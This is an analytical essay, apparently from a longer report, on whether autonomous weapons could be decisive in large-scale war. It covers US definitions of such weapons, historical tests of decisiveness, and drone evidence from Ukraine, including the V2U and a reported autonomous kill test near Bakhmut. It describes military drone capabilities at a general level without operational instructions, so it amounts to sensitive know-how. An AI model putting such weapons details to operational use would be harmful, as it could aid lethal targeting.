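# Whether Autonomous Weapons Could Be Decisive in Large-Scale War

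## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had simple examples for decades, such as land mines and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Interest has grown because drones now carry out most strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and some have begun to carry software that recognises vehicles in camera images.

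Strategists disagree about how autonomous weapons would affect a large-scale war, meaning sustained fighting between states that commit a large part of their armed forces and industry. Some expect a state that fields them in great numbers to beat one that cannot. Others expect the enemy to copy them, jam them and adjust, as armies did with earlier inventions. Christian, Jewish and Islamic writers have asked whether machines like these appear in the final war of their scriptures. Much of the disagreement arises because people on every side use "autonomous" loosely, often for any aircraft without a pilot on board.

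### Who selects the target

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, describes this as the predominant view and finds variations of it at the International Committee of the Red Cross and among critics of the weapons.

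Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does without a person, not on what it is made of or whether it uses artificial intelligence. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a purely mechanical device can qualify. An advanced drone that uses AI extensively is not autonomous if a person picks every target.

The Department contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to hit. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. An officer who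 orders an attack on the six tanks at a river crossing has therefore selected the target. If the officer orders the destruction of any tank in the valley, the weapon selects the targets and is autonomous.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the same text defines an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role.

Other definitions are stricter. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood think that wording served a political aim. They think the American definition, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They would start with something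 close to it and add details for each purpose, such as what the weapon may attack and where. The breadth also makes military evidence harder to weigh. A ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts trucks across a province can both be autonomous weapons, but the success of the first is weak evidence of how well the second would work.

### One strike, step by step

An attack on a supply truck behind the front has five steps. A person or machine searches an area, identifies an object as an enemy truck, chooses it over other possible targets, approves the attack and carries it out.

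With a remote-controlled drone, people do all five. The best-known type is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, counts three to six people behind a single FPV strike. Besides the pilot, there is an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Electronic warfare is the jamming or deceiving of radio links, satellite navigation and sensors. If jamming cuts the link, most such drones fall or drift off course.

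Terminal guidance automates only the last part of the flight. The pilot finds the truck and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. Jamming over that distance no longer saves the truck. The Department still names terminal guidance as a function that a semi-autonomous weapon may have, because a person chose the truck.

A loitering munition circles over an area and then dives on its target with a built-in warhead. The term describes how the weapon flies and does not specify how autonomous it is. Before the 2023 revision, analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that a munition that waits for the right moment to strike falls outside the definition if a person designated the target beforehand. Other loitering munitions search for targets themselves.

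When a weapon is autonomous from launch, a person decides to send it and limits it to an area, a period of time and a kind of target. The weapon then finds and attacks targets within those limits on its own. Human judgment still applies, but before launch, and to a category of targets rather than the specific truck the camera detects.

| Step | Remote-controlled drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Loitering munition sent at a chosen target | Weapon autonomous from launch |
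|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person, sometimes with software prompts | Person | Machine |
| Choose | Person | Person | Person | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Person | Person | No separate step; a person approved the launch |
| Attack | Person steers to impact | Software steers the last part | Machine waits, then dives | Machine |

Real operations can be hard to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. The commander selected a formation, and a drone that searches the area for single tanks may find some that never belonged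 to it. Tan wants the Pentagon to say how tightly a commander must define a target group.

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, so two hundred drones flown by two hundred pilots are not a swarm. Coordination alone does not make a weapon autonomous, because the members of a swarm can divide up routes and timing among themselves while a person chooses what they attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

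Soldiers and lawyers often describe human control by a person's place in a "loop", the cycle from finding a target to striking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon can attack only targets that a person has selected, which matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Department calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system and classes it as autonomous. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the weapon after activation, or nobody can intervene.

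A supervisor on the loop needs a working radio link and enough time to react. If a drone loses contact, the supervisor is out of the loop, even though the drone's software hasn't changed. The Department tries to address this by requiring that weapons be designed to complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise to break it off or get further input from an operator. Under heavy jamming, a weapon that can't stay within those limits can only break off the attack, because it can't reach an operator.

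How much human control is enough is a separate question, and governments describe it differently. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose because the right level varies with the setting. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Tan finds such phrases just as ambiguous.

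The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires extra review for some of them. Lawfare has noted that many people inside and outside the Pentagon have wrongly believed that it bans them. Three senior officials must approve a weapon subject to this review before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. A military service that wants a new weapon quickly therefore has some reason to describe it as semi-autonomous.

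### Three hard cases

A land mine seems to meet the definition, since soldiers arm it and leave, and it explodes under whoever comes along. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it an autonomous weapon in that sense in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), and Lundgren and Wood agree that the American wording covers it. The Department excludes mines by listing them among the things the directive does not apply to. One could also argue that mines fall outside the definition because the glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target, and a pressure plate only reacts to weight. That argument seems sound for the simplest mines and weaker for any mine with sensors that tell a tank from a car. Either way, the strategists who expect autonomous weapons to win wars have in mind machines that search for the enemy, which a mine cannot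 do.

The Israeli Harpy, one of the weapons Tan discusses, is a loitering munition that flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target but need not know of any particular radar. Since a class of targets is not a specific target group, the Harpy, which is decades old, is autonomous when used this way. A radar-homing missile fired at a radar the crew has already located can be semi-autonomous. Lundgren and Wood put such anti-radiation missiles in general under the definition of autonomous weapons, but the Department counts a homing munition as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that make the chosen target the only one its seeker is likely to find. Weapons with very similar seekers can therefore be classified differently depending on how people use them. The Harpy's targets are also easy to recognize because military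 radars transmit signals, whereas an army truck under trees looks much like a farmer's truck.

The third case is orchestration software, which has no warhead. It combines sensor data and assigns targets and tasks across many weapons. Suppose it detects a truck in a video feed, picks the nearest drone and sends it the coordinates, and the drone flies there and homes in. Taken alone, the drone only attacks the target it was given. But no person selected the truck, and the software can't count as the operator because an operator must be a person. The drone and software together therefore select and engage a target without an operator, so on a plain reading of the definition, the pair is already an autonomous weapon system.

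Command software and the drones it directs may never be reviewed together, because the directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" and an army can buy the software separately. To close this gap, Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They argue that the lethal decision is moving from the munition to the software that directs it, so rules that cover only munitions will not cover the software making that decision.

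The reasoning is persuasive for software that does select targets. Bondar and Mande's wider wording is harder to defend, because it would also cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that only sorts intelligence reports for an analyst, so Lundgren and Wood's objection to the breadth of the existing text would apply here too. The proposal is also somewhat premature. Ukraine's Delta, the system Bondar and Mande admire most, combines sensor feeds into one picture, keeps drones out of each other's way and analyses video. They forecast that software of this kind will "soon" select targets without a human. For now, the useful question about any such program is whether a person still chooses from the options it presents.

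### The revision ordered in June 2026

The Pentagon has had a chance to settle these matters. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No credible public report of a new text had appeared by early December, and Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated 3 November, still quote the 2023 wording as the American definition. The Department may have finished an update without announcing it, but the 2023 definition is the one to use until a new text appears.

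Congress may act as well. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with its own rules for autonomous weapons. The bill stresses human judgment and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### Drones are not yet autonomy

Official language often conflates autonomous weapons with drones, although most drones now in combat have human pilots. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described its purpose as fusing and improving military drone operations. Specialists can be inconsistent too. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that takes a goal and works out the route, the target and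 the manner of attack for itself. A few pages later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps the first statement applies a stricter standard, since a weapon can pass the directive's test without planning its own route. Even so, a reader who saw only one of these statements would misjudge how much combat evidence exists.

The record for the United States is even more limited. As of July 2026, Tan knew of no report that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement denying it.

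The drone war provides good evidence about what autonomous weapons would share with piloted ones, such as low cost, large numbers and the danger of moving in view of a camera, but much less about what autonomy would add. Each FPV strike today takes three to six people, and most of the drones fail when they lose their link. A weapon that selected its own targets might need fewer people and keep working without a link, or it might hit decoys and farm trucks instead. Strike footage seldom helps settle this, because the last seconds before impact look much the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target.

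## What it means for a weapon to decide a war

A weapon can help its owner win almost every fight and still not win the war. *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) recounts that after the Vietnam War, the American colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be so but was "also irrelevant". Someone who calls autonomous weapons "decisive" may mean that they will destroy a tank company, overrun a province or force a government to accept terms. Evidence that they can destroy a tank company does little to show that they can force a government to accept terms.

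### Engagements, campaigns and wars

An engagement is a single fight, and a campaign is a series of operations with a common military aim, such as conquering a region. Bartholomees, a military historian at the US Army War College, calls success in an engagement tactical victory, success in a campaign operational victory and success in a war strategic victory. Ground taken, prisoners and losses are fairly good measures of the first two. Success in a war is judged by its political outcome, and that judgement can change. Britain, France and the United States seemed to have won outright in 1918, but historians now generally think the war left the underlying quarrels unresolved and made some of them worse.

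Bartholomees separates achievement (how well a side carried out its strategy) from decisiveness (how far the war settled the dispute). In *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory* (2002), the strategist Colin Gray also warned against treating decisive victory as all or nothing, since a lesser "strategic success" or "strategic advantage" may serve a government's goals well enough. For the historian Michael Howard, a war is decisive only if the loser accepts the result and the winner eventually treats the loser as a partner. No weapon could meet that standard alone, because meeting it depends on the terms the winner offers.

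American military doctrine uses "decisive" much more loosely. A "decisive point" in a campaign plan is one that gives a commander "a marked advantage", according to the manual as quoted in War on the Rocks. West Point's Modern War Institute concluded from a field study in 2025 that unmanned systems "will be decisive" in all other major future conflicts. That is easy to believe in the doctrinal sense, but it is much harder to show that such systems will change who wins.

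### The removal test

A weapon is decisive in a war if, without it, the war would have had a different winner or a substantially different settlement. The test is to imagine the same war with one side using the best substitute it could have had for the weapon. For example, an army that suddenly lost its trucks would collapse, so the test instead considers an army that never had trucks and therefore built more railways and kept more horses. If the war would have ended on the same terms a year later, the weapon was not decisive, however destructive that extra year would have been.

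The test identifies necessary causes, those without which the result would not have happened. A sufficient cause would have produced the result whatever else had been different, and hardly any weapon does that. To win a war, tanks also need fuel, crews, a plan and usually an enemy who makes mistakes. The test can also miss advantages that matter when a side has several, each large enough to win the war. Removing any one of them would not change the result, so none of them counts as decisive.

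Judging whether a weapon decided a war takes more care when both sides have it. Suppose two armies each have a million drones and neither can advance. If only one army lost its drones, it would collapse, but if both did, the front might stay roughly where it is. So both armies need drones, but drones are not winning the war for either. To say that a weapon won a war in which both sides used it, one has to identify an advantage in numbers, quality or use, and then consider how the war would have gone if only that advantage were removed.

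A weapon can also be decisive in a war that ends in stalemate. If its owner would have been conquered without it, the weapon has greatly changed the settlement.

### German armour in 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. Its armoured divisions came through the Ardennes forest, crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

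In 1940 the Allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour. Germany gained its advantage by massing its tanks in ten divisions, giving them radios and supporting them with aircraft. An older school of historians believed Germany had worked out this new method of war, blitzkrieg, in advance. Karl-Heinz Frieser argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the campaign was largely an improvised gamble, and Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, stressed the Allied failure to see where the main attack would come.

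In both of these later accounts, the tanks alone were not sufficient. Had France kept a strong mobile reserve behind Sedan, the same divisions might have failed. But the tanks were probably necessary, since German infantry on foot could hardly have reached the Channel before the Allies pulled back. There is therefore a good case that massed armour decided the campaign.

But Germany lost the war. According to a Hoover Institution review of his book *The Allure of Battle*, the historian Cathal Nolan sees a pattern in which early German success led to "hubris and long-war catastrophe" as coalitions formed in response. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Nolan also believes the invasion of the Soviet Union would have failed even if Moscow had fallen in 1941, because Germany lacked the supplies and the men. Whether tanks were decisive depends on where one draws the limits of the war. If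 Britain had made peace in the summer of 1940, historians would probably say that tanks had decided it.

### The atomic bombs in 1945

The test is simple to state for the atomic bomb because only the United States had it. By August 1945 Japan had lost Okinawa, and blockade and firebombing were wrecking its economy. People dispute what made Japan surrender when it did, but nobody seriously argues that it would have won without the bombing of Hiroshima.

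The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) judged that Japan would "in all probability" have surrendered before 1 November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or a planned invasion. Critics of the atomic bombings have relied on this judgment ever since, but it is weak support. The US Army Heritage and Education Center warns that the people most committed to the decisiveness of airpower wrote the survey's summary volumes, and the historian Barton Bernstein found that the survey's own evidence contradicts its conclusion.

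Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, tests each cause of Japan's surrender separately. Japan's leaders had hoped Moscow would mediate a peace. The day after Hiroshima, the foreign minister cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press for an answer, and the Supreme War Council did not meet until 9 August, after Soviet troops had invaded Manchuria. Hasegawa concludes that the Soviet attack alone would almost certainly have led Japan to surrender before November, but that the two bombs alone probably would not have.

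Sadao Asada disagrees. In his reply to Hasegawa in *TSUYOSHI HASEGAWA vs. SADAO ASADA*, he points out that senior generals wanted to fight on even after the Soviet attack. The emperor overruled them, and Asada thinks the shock of the bomb moved him to do so. He also says Hasegawa's counterfactual history "lacks credibility". Asada relies in part on the postwar testimony of Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, that the bomb alone would have been enough. Hasegawa distrusts Kido, who wanted the emperor to get the credit for peace and who in 1967 called both the bomb and the Soviet attack crucial. Richard Overy's newer history, *Rain of Ruin*, treats the bombs as one of several causes that are hard to separate, and the Asian Review of Books found it convincing.

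Hasegawa's chronology is the stronger evidence about what the government did, but it cannot show what the emperor would have done if only the bombs had fallen. The timing of the surrender may also have affected the settlement. Hasegawa expects that if Japan had held out until September, Soviet forces would have finished taking Manchuria and the Kuril Islands, and Stalin would have pressed for part of Hokkaido. If the bombs shortened the war even slightly, they may have spared Japan a partition. That would make them decisive under the definition, though they did not change who won.

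### Precision weapons in 1991

In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait after about 100 hours of ground combat. Wirtz (2025) recalls in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* why many strategists took the result as proof of a new era. Guided weapons had disabled Iraqi command posts, and satellite navigation had let American armoured divisions cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard.

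Shurkin's *The Future of War, Part 1* calls the same victory perhaps "the most-overdetermined" in military history. The coalition also had command of the air, better-trained troops and an isolated enemy. In the 1990s, the American political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the losses were so lopsided because Iraqi units made mistakes that exposed them to advanced weapons, and that neither the weapons nor the mistakes would have been enough alone.

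Precision weapons decided many engagements, but without them the coalition would very probably still have retaken Kuwait, more slowly and with more deaths. The weapons may have mattered more before the fighting began, because the US Senate authorised the war by only 52 votes to 47 and might have rejected it if senators had expected a longer, deadlier campaign. The settlement was also more limited than the battlefield victory. Saddam Hussein stayed in power and, as Bartholomees notes, could therefore claim a strategic win.

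### A revolution can leave a war undecided

The Gulf War popularised the phrase "revolution in military affairs", which means a change in technology, doctrine and organisation that makes older ways of fighting uncompetitive. Soviet theorists had developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, when they predicted that networks of sensors and precision weapons could give the first side to build them an advantage of more than ten to one. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment then put more weight on doctrine and organisation. Andrew Krepinevich wrote in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, that the victory over Iraq suggested to many people that such a revolution was in its early stages.

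A weapon can revolutionise how armies must fight without deciding how the war ends. If two states go through the same revolution together, each may have to rebuild its army yet gain no advantage over the other. A modest improvement, such as a better radio, could decide a war between evenly matched states even though it doesn't revolutionise how they fight.

Colin Gray (1996), in *The Changing Nature of Warfare*, was among the early sceptics. He accepted that information technology might change how states fight, but denied that it would change what war is, a use of force to make an enemy comply. As Wirtz sets out his case, Gray thought enthusiasts talked too much about machines and too little about politics. He had six more specific reservations:

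- Success invites a response. In war, "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday."
- Enemies copy weapons, and they copy quickly when the technology comes from the commercial market.
- An army that depends on a steady flow of data suffers when someone interrupts it.
- New systems mostly help older forces do their work, and the final say belongs to "the man on the scene with the gun", a phrase Gray took from the naval strategist J. C. Wylie.
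- The future is seldom the present with more of everything.
- Historical analogies mislead, including Gray's own.

Copying and countermeasures erode the advantage that the removal test is meant to detect, so Gray's reservations give good reason to doubt that any weapon will dominate for decades. They matter less in a short war, which may end before the enemy catches up. Gray himself thought the new systems might sometimes determine the outcome. Wylie's remark also assumes that only people can hold ground, and Wirtz ends by wondering whether a drone might one day be the one on the scene with the gun.

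### Zagorodnyuk and Mandle on Ukraine

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that the war in Ukraine meets the definition. His test is whether established doctrines stop working, so that armies that keep following them can no longer compete. He thinks railways and the telegraph fail this test because they transformed supply and command but not the basic logic of battle.

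He argues that Ukraine passes because several changes reinforce one another. Both sides now have precise mass, meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Control of the air at high altitude no longer protects troops from small drones near the ground. Shared video and sensor data expose any large formation, so Russian infantry attack in groups of a few. Units also modify their drones within weeks or days, often in their own workshops. He does not base this argument on autonomy, and says fully autonomous weapons are still immature.

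Layton Mandle, a postdoctoral fellow at the US Army War College, reaches the opposite conclusion in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (2025), because drones have not changed strategic outcomes, their offensive value falls as countermeasures improve, and they still depend on people. Ukraine was the first to use drones in novel ways, but Russia built its own arsenal, and neither side gained a decisive strategic advantage. Huge stocks of drones did not make up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers.

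The two authors were looking at different stages of the war. The college's online journal, War Room, lists Mandle's article under 8 May 2025. The text fits that date, since Mandle treats announcements from December 2024 as recent and reports that analysts expect peace talks in 2025 and probably a costly Russian victory. Copies of the article carry dates as late as 31 August 2026, apparently because the journal prints the current date above its articles.

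Some of Mandle's evidence is out of date. Mandle attributed only 10 to 15 per cent of destroyed vehicles to FPV drones. Zagorodnyuk, writing in April 2026 while the war was still going on, attributes more than 80 per cent of Russian casualties to drone units, though vehicle losses and casualties are not directly comparable. Mandle also wrote that conventional munitions still dominated Ukraine's long-range fire, but by 2026 Ukraine was using drones against depots, command posts and air defences up to about 300 kilometres behind the front.

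Newer evidence explains at most part of the disagreement, because Salinas and LeVay (2025) announced the start of a military revolution in *Military Revolutions from the Spanish Tercio to First-Person View Drones* just one week after Mandle's article appeared. Mandle expects a revolutionary weapon to change who wins, whereas Zagorodnyuk asks only whether the old methods still work. Zagorodnyuk has the better case on the ordinary meaning of a revolution in military affairs, at least for armies fighting as the two in this war do. Wirtz can still imagine a stronger force, with superior sensors, jamming and drones that hunt other drones, breaking through before the defenders' drones had much effect. Mandle is still right that drones have not won the war for anyone.

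Mandle did not consider what would have happened to Ukraine without drones. Ukraine might well have lost much more territory, in which case piloted drones could already be decisive in the defensive sense. Mandle does predict that autonomous swarms will overwhelm any opponent who lacks them, because people will be too slow to respond. This forecast assumes that only one side has swarms, so it gives little indication of what would happen if both did.

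Both authors can accept that a revolution may make wars less decisive. Zagorodnyuk writes that earlier revolutions generally favoured the attacker, while the present one has so far favoured defence and denied ground to both sides. Something similar has happened before. A few years after Prussia's quick victory over France in 1870–71, its commander, Helmuth von Moltke, doubted that any great power could beat a strong opponent quickly again. His reasons, according to The Daily Beast, were that the latest weapons favoured the defender and that industrial societies could mobilise vast resources. He was proved right in the First World War, when every major army had to learn a new way of fighting and the western front hardly moved for most of four years.

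### A yardstick for autonomous weapons

Anyone who predicts that autonomous weapons will decide a large-scale war has to say which side will have the advantage and what that advantage is. The fair comparison is with the same state, with the same factories, fighting with as many piloted drones as its crews and radio links can support. Autonomy was decisive if the state would have lost without it or had to accept a much worse settlement, even if all autonomy did was prevent a conquest. If the state would have won on similar terms anyway, autonomy only made the victory faster or cheaper.

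Any argument that a weapon would decide a war must assume that the enemy can copy it, jam it and adjust to it for as long as the war lasts. A test in which a swarm destroys a tank company is evidence only about engagements. To show that the swarm could decide a war, someone would also have to explain how such wins would take or hold territory, and why the losing government would then accept terms instead of fighting on.

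## The combat record in Ukraine and Iran

Most of the combat evidence about armed drones comes from three wars. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Israel fought Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In all three, people chose the targets of nearly every drone. Known attacks by drones that chose their own targets are rare enough to examine one at a time.

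### Drones' share of the fighting in Ukraine

Drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, according to recent estimates. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute report, Kasapoğlu estimates that they caused 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides in 2025. Zagorodnyuk gives similar figures, as do Bondar and Mande at CSIS.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strike missions, both sides | Drones fly about 80 per cent | CSIS |
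| Russian casualties | Drone units, a fifth of Ukraine's personnel, cause more than 80 per cent | Zagorodnyuk |
| Casualties on both sides, 2025 | Drones cause 70 to 80 per cent | Kasapoğlu |
| Ukrainian drone use | Hundreds of thousands a month, of about 400 types | CSIS |
| Ukrainian drone output, 2025 | About 4 million | Zagorodnyuk |
| Russian long-range attack drones | About 5,300 in October 2025 | CSIS |
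| The same, including decoys | More than 8,000 in May 2026, a record | Kasapoğlu |

These authors all advocate military reforms. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to build better software for commanding drones, while Zagorodnyuk, who chairs a think tank in Kyiv, and Kasapoğlu want NATO armies to learn from Ukraine faster. They probably rely on much the same Ukrainian reporting, so their agreement shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. Ukraine also awards its drone units points for filmed hits, and the units exchange these points for equipment. Officials check the footage, but crews still have an incentive to film every success and claim doubtful hits.

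The figures for output and use are at least consistent, since four million drones a year is about 330,000 a month. The two 80 per cent figures measure different things, because a share of missions includes drones that missed, crashed or lost their link.

Even an accurate casualty share would be a poor measure of what drones added. It would understate their contribution by leaving out soldiers whom artillery killed after a drone spotted them, and overstate it by including soldiers whom a mortar would have hit anyway. Nobody has published a good estimate of either error.

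None of these figures separates drones by who chose the target. An FPV pilot chooses it during the flight. The Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds as the Geran, normally flies to coordinates a person entered before launch. Some long-range drones also have a live pilot, and Zagorodnyuk reports that in February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the Starlink satellite network to control them. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target an operator had already picked. The statistics therefore describe a war of remote-controlled drones, some with terminal guidance.

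### Why counts of vehicle losses disagree

In May 2025, Mandle estimated that FPV drones accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of destroyed vehicles, which looks low compared with other estimates. Another figure in circulation is that FPV drones caused half of Russia's losses of the T-90, its most modern tank in wide use. Kasapoğlu puts their share of damaged vehicles at about 40 per cent in 2024 and a reported 60 to 70 per cent by early 2025.

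These numbers can differ widely and still all be genuine. Mandle counted vehicles destroyed by FPV drones, while Kasapoğlu counted vehicles damaged by either FPV drones or munitions dropped from drones. A small warhead often disables a vehicle without destroying it, so drones will usually account for a larger share of damaged vehicles than of destroyed ones. T-90s are also a small and unusual part of the total. Drone crews will use more drones on a valuable tank than on a truck, and the T-90's armour protects it better against some other weapons.

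Attribution is harder when more than one weapon contributes to a kill. If a mine stops a tank, the crew flees, and an FPV drone destroys the tank an hour later by flying through the open hatch, one analyst may credit the mine and another the drone. Drones also film their strikes, while artillery fire often leaves no video, so counts based on footage tend to overcount drone kills.

Drone use grew quickly during 2024 and 2025, which can explain some of the gap between older and newer figures. But Mandle's estimate and Kasapoğlu's highest one refer to nearly the same months, so the difference between them probably has more to do with what they counted. Neither number should be treated as drones' share of vehicle losses in general.

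### Ground robots and the assault near Kharkiv

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry. A brigade spokesman said dozens of machines took part. Some ground vehicles carried machine guns, others laid or cleared mines, and FPV drones flew overhead. People controlled the machines remotely and chose what to attack. The spokesman also said the attack destroyed Russian positions, but the brigade is the main source for that claim.

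Kasapoğlu reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian forces took a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots. President Volodymyr Zelensky called this a first, which is consistent with the earlier assault near Lyptsi if the machines there destroyed positions without occupying them. The two operations show that a unit with enough operators and working radio links can keep its infantry out of the most dangerous part of an attack, but not that a machine can fight by itself.

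Most ground robots carry ammunition, water and fuel forward, lay mines and bring back the wounded. Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, and he has promised the army 50,000 robots in 2026. Ukraine's General Staff says they can cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. These figures all come from a government that is short of soldiers and wants the public to know it is sparing them. Kasapoğlu also writes that ground robots account for 90 per cent of Ukraine's military activity around contested places such as Pokrovsk. That is believable for supply runs but not for all military activity, since aerial drones, artillery and infantry fight there too.

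### The raid on Russian airfields

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's Security Service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Its agents had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. One of the bases was in Siberia, thousands of kilometres from Ukraine.

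Ukraine said that each drone had its own operator, who controlled it through Russian mobile phone networks. Its Security Service also said that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads went off when they reached a designated target. If this account is accurate, people chose the bases and aircraft beforehand, and software took over some of the flying. That is closer to terminal guidance than to an autonomous weapon, although early coverage often called it an AI attack.

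Ukraine claimed that its drones hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that up to 20 were hit and about 10 destroyed. Even the lower estimate is a remarkable return on drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each, because Russia no longer builds most of the bomber types it lost.

Spiderweb was a great success as an engagement, but its contribution to the wider campaign was probably modest. The raid did not stop the bombing of Ukrainian cities. That October, according to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. Bombers carry some of the missiles but none of the drones, so Russia could keep up its bombing with fewer aircraft.

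### Russia's V2U

The V2U is a small Russian winged attack drone that Ukrainian forces began to find in early 2025, mainly in the Sumy region. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence published a description of captured V2Us and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. It carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video. It could navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images.

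In normal use, people choose an area and load the images and the recognition software. The V2U flies there, looks for something it has learned to recognise, and dives at it. Such a drone would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Bondar and Mande think the V2U has brought Russia closer than anyone else to a drone that can carry out a whole mission from a stated goal.

Most of the public evidence concerns the V2U's capabilities rather than its performance in combat. Ukrainian specialists have described its parts in detail, but finding recognition software in a wreck doesn't prove that the software chose what the drone hit. No one has published a hit rate that can be compared with a piloted drone's. Ukraine also had some reason to stress the Nvidia computer, since it wants Western governments to stop such parts from reaching Russia.

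### The test near Bakhmut

The first publicly reported case in which people acknowledge sending autonomous drones to kill, and say the drones did so, is a Ukrainian test from 2024. It became known in June 2026, when the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described it to New Scientist at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. According to his account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched them to a mode in which they searched for targets and attacked without a radio link.

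People chose the area and launched the drones. After launch, nobody could see the drones' video or call off an attack. In Kokhanovskyy's words, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later flew piloted drones over the area to check the results and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person, and its rules prohibit AI control in the final stage of an attack. The story's only source is a man who makes and sells drones. He has a commercial reason to boast, but he is somewhat less likely to have made the story up because it contradicts his government's account.

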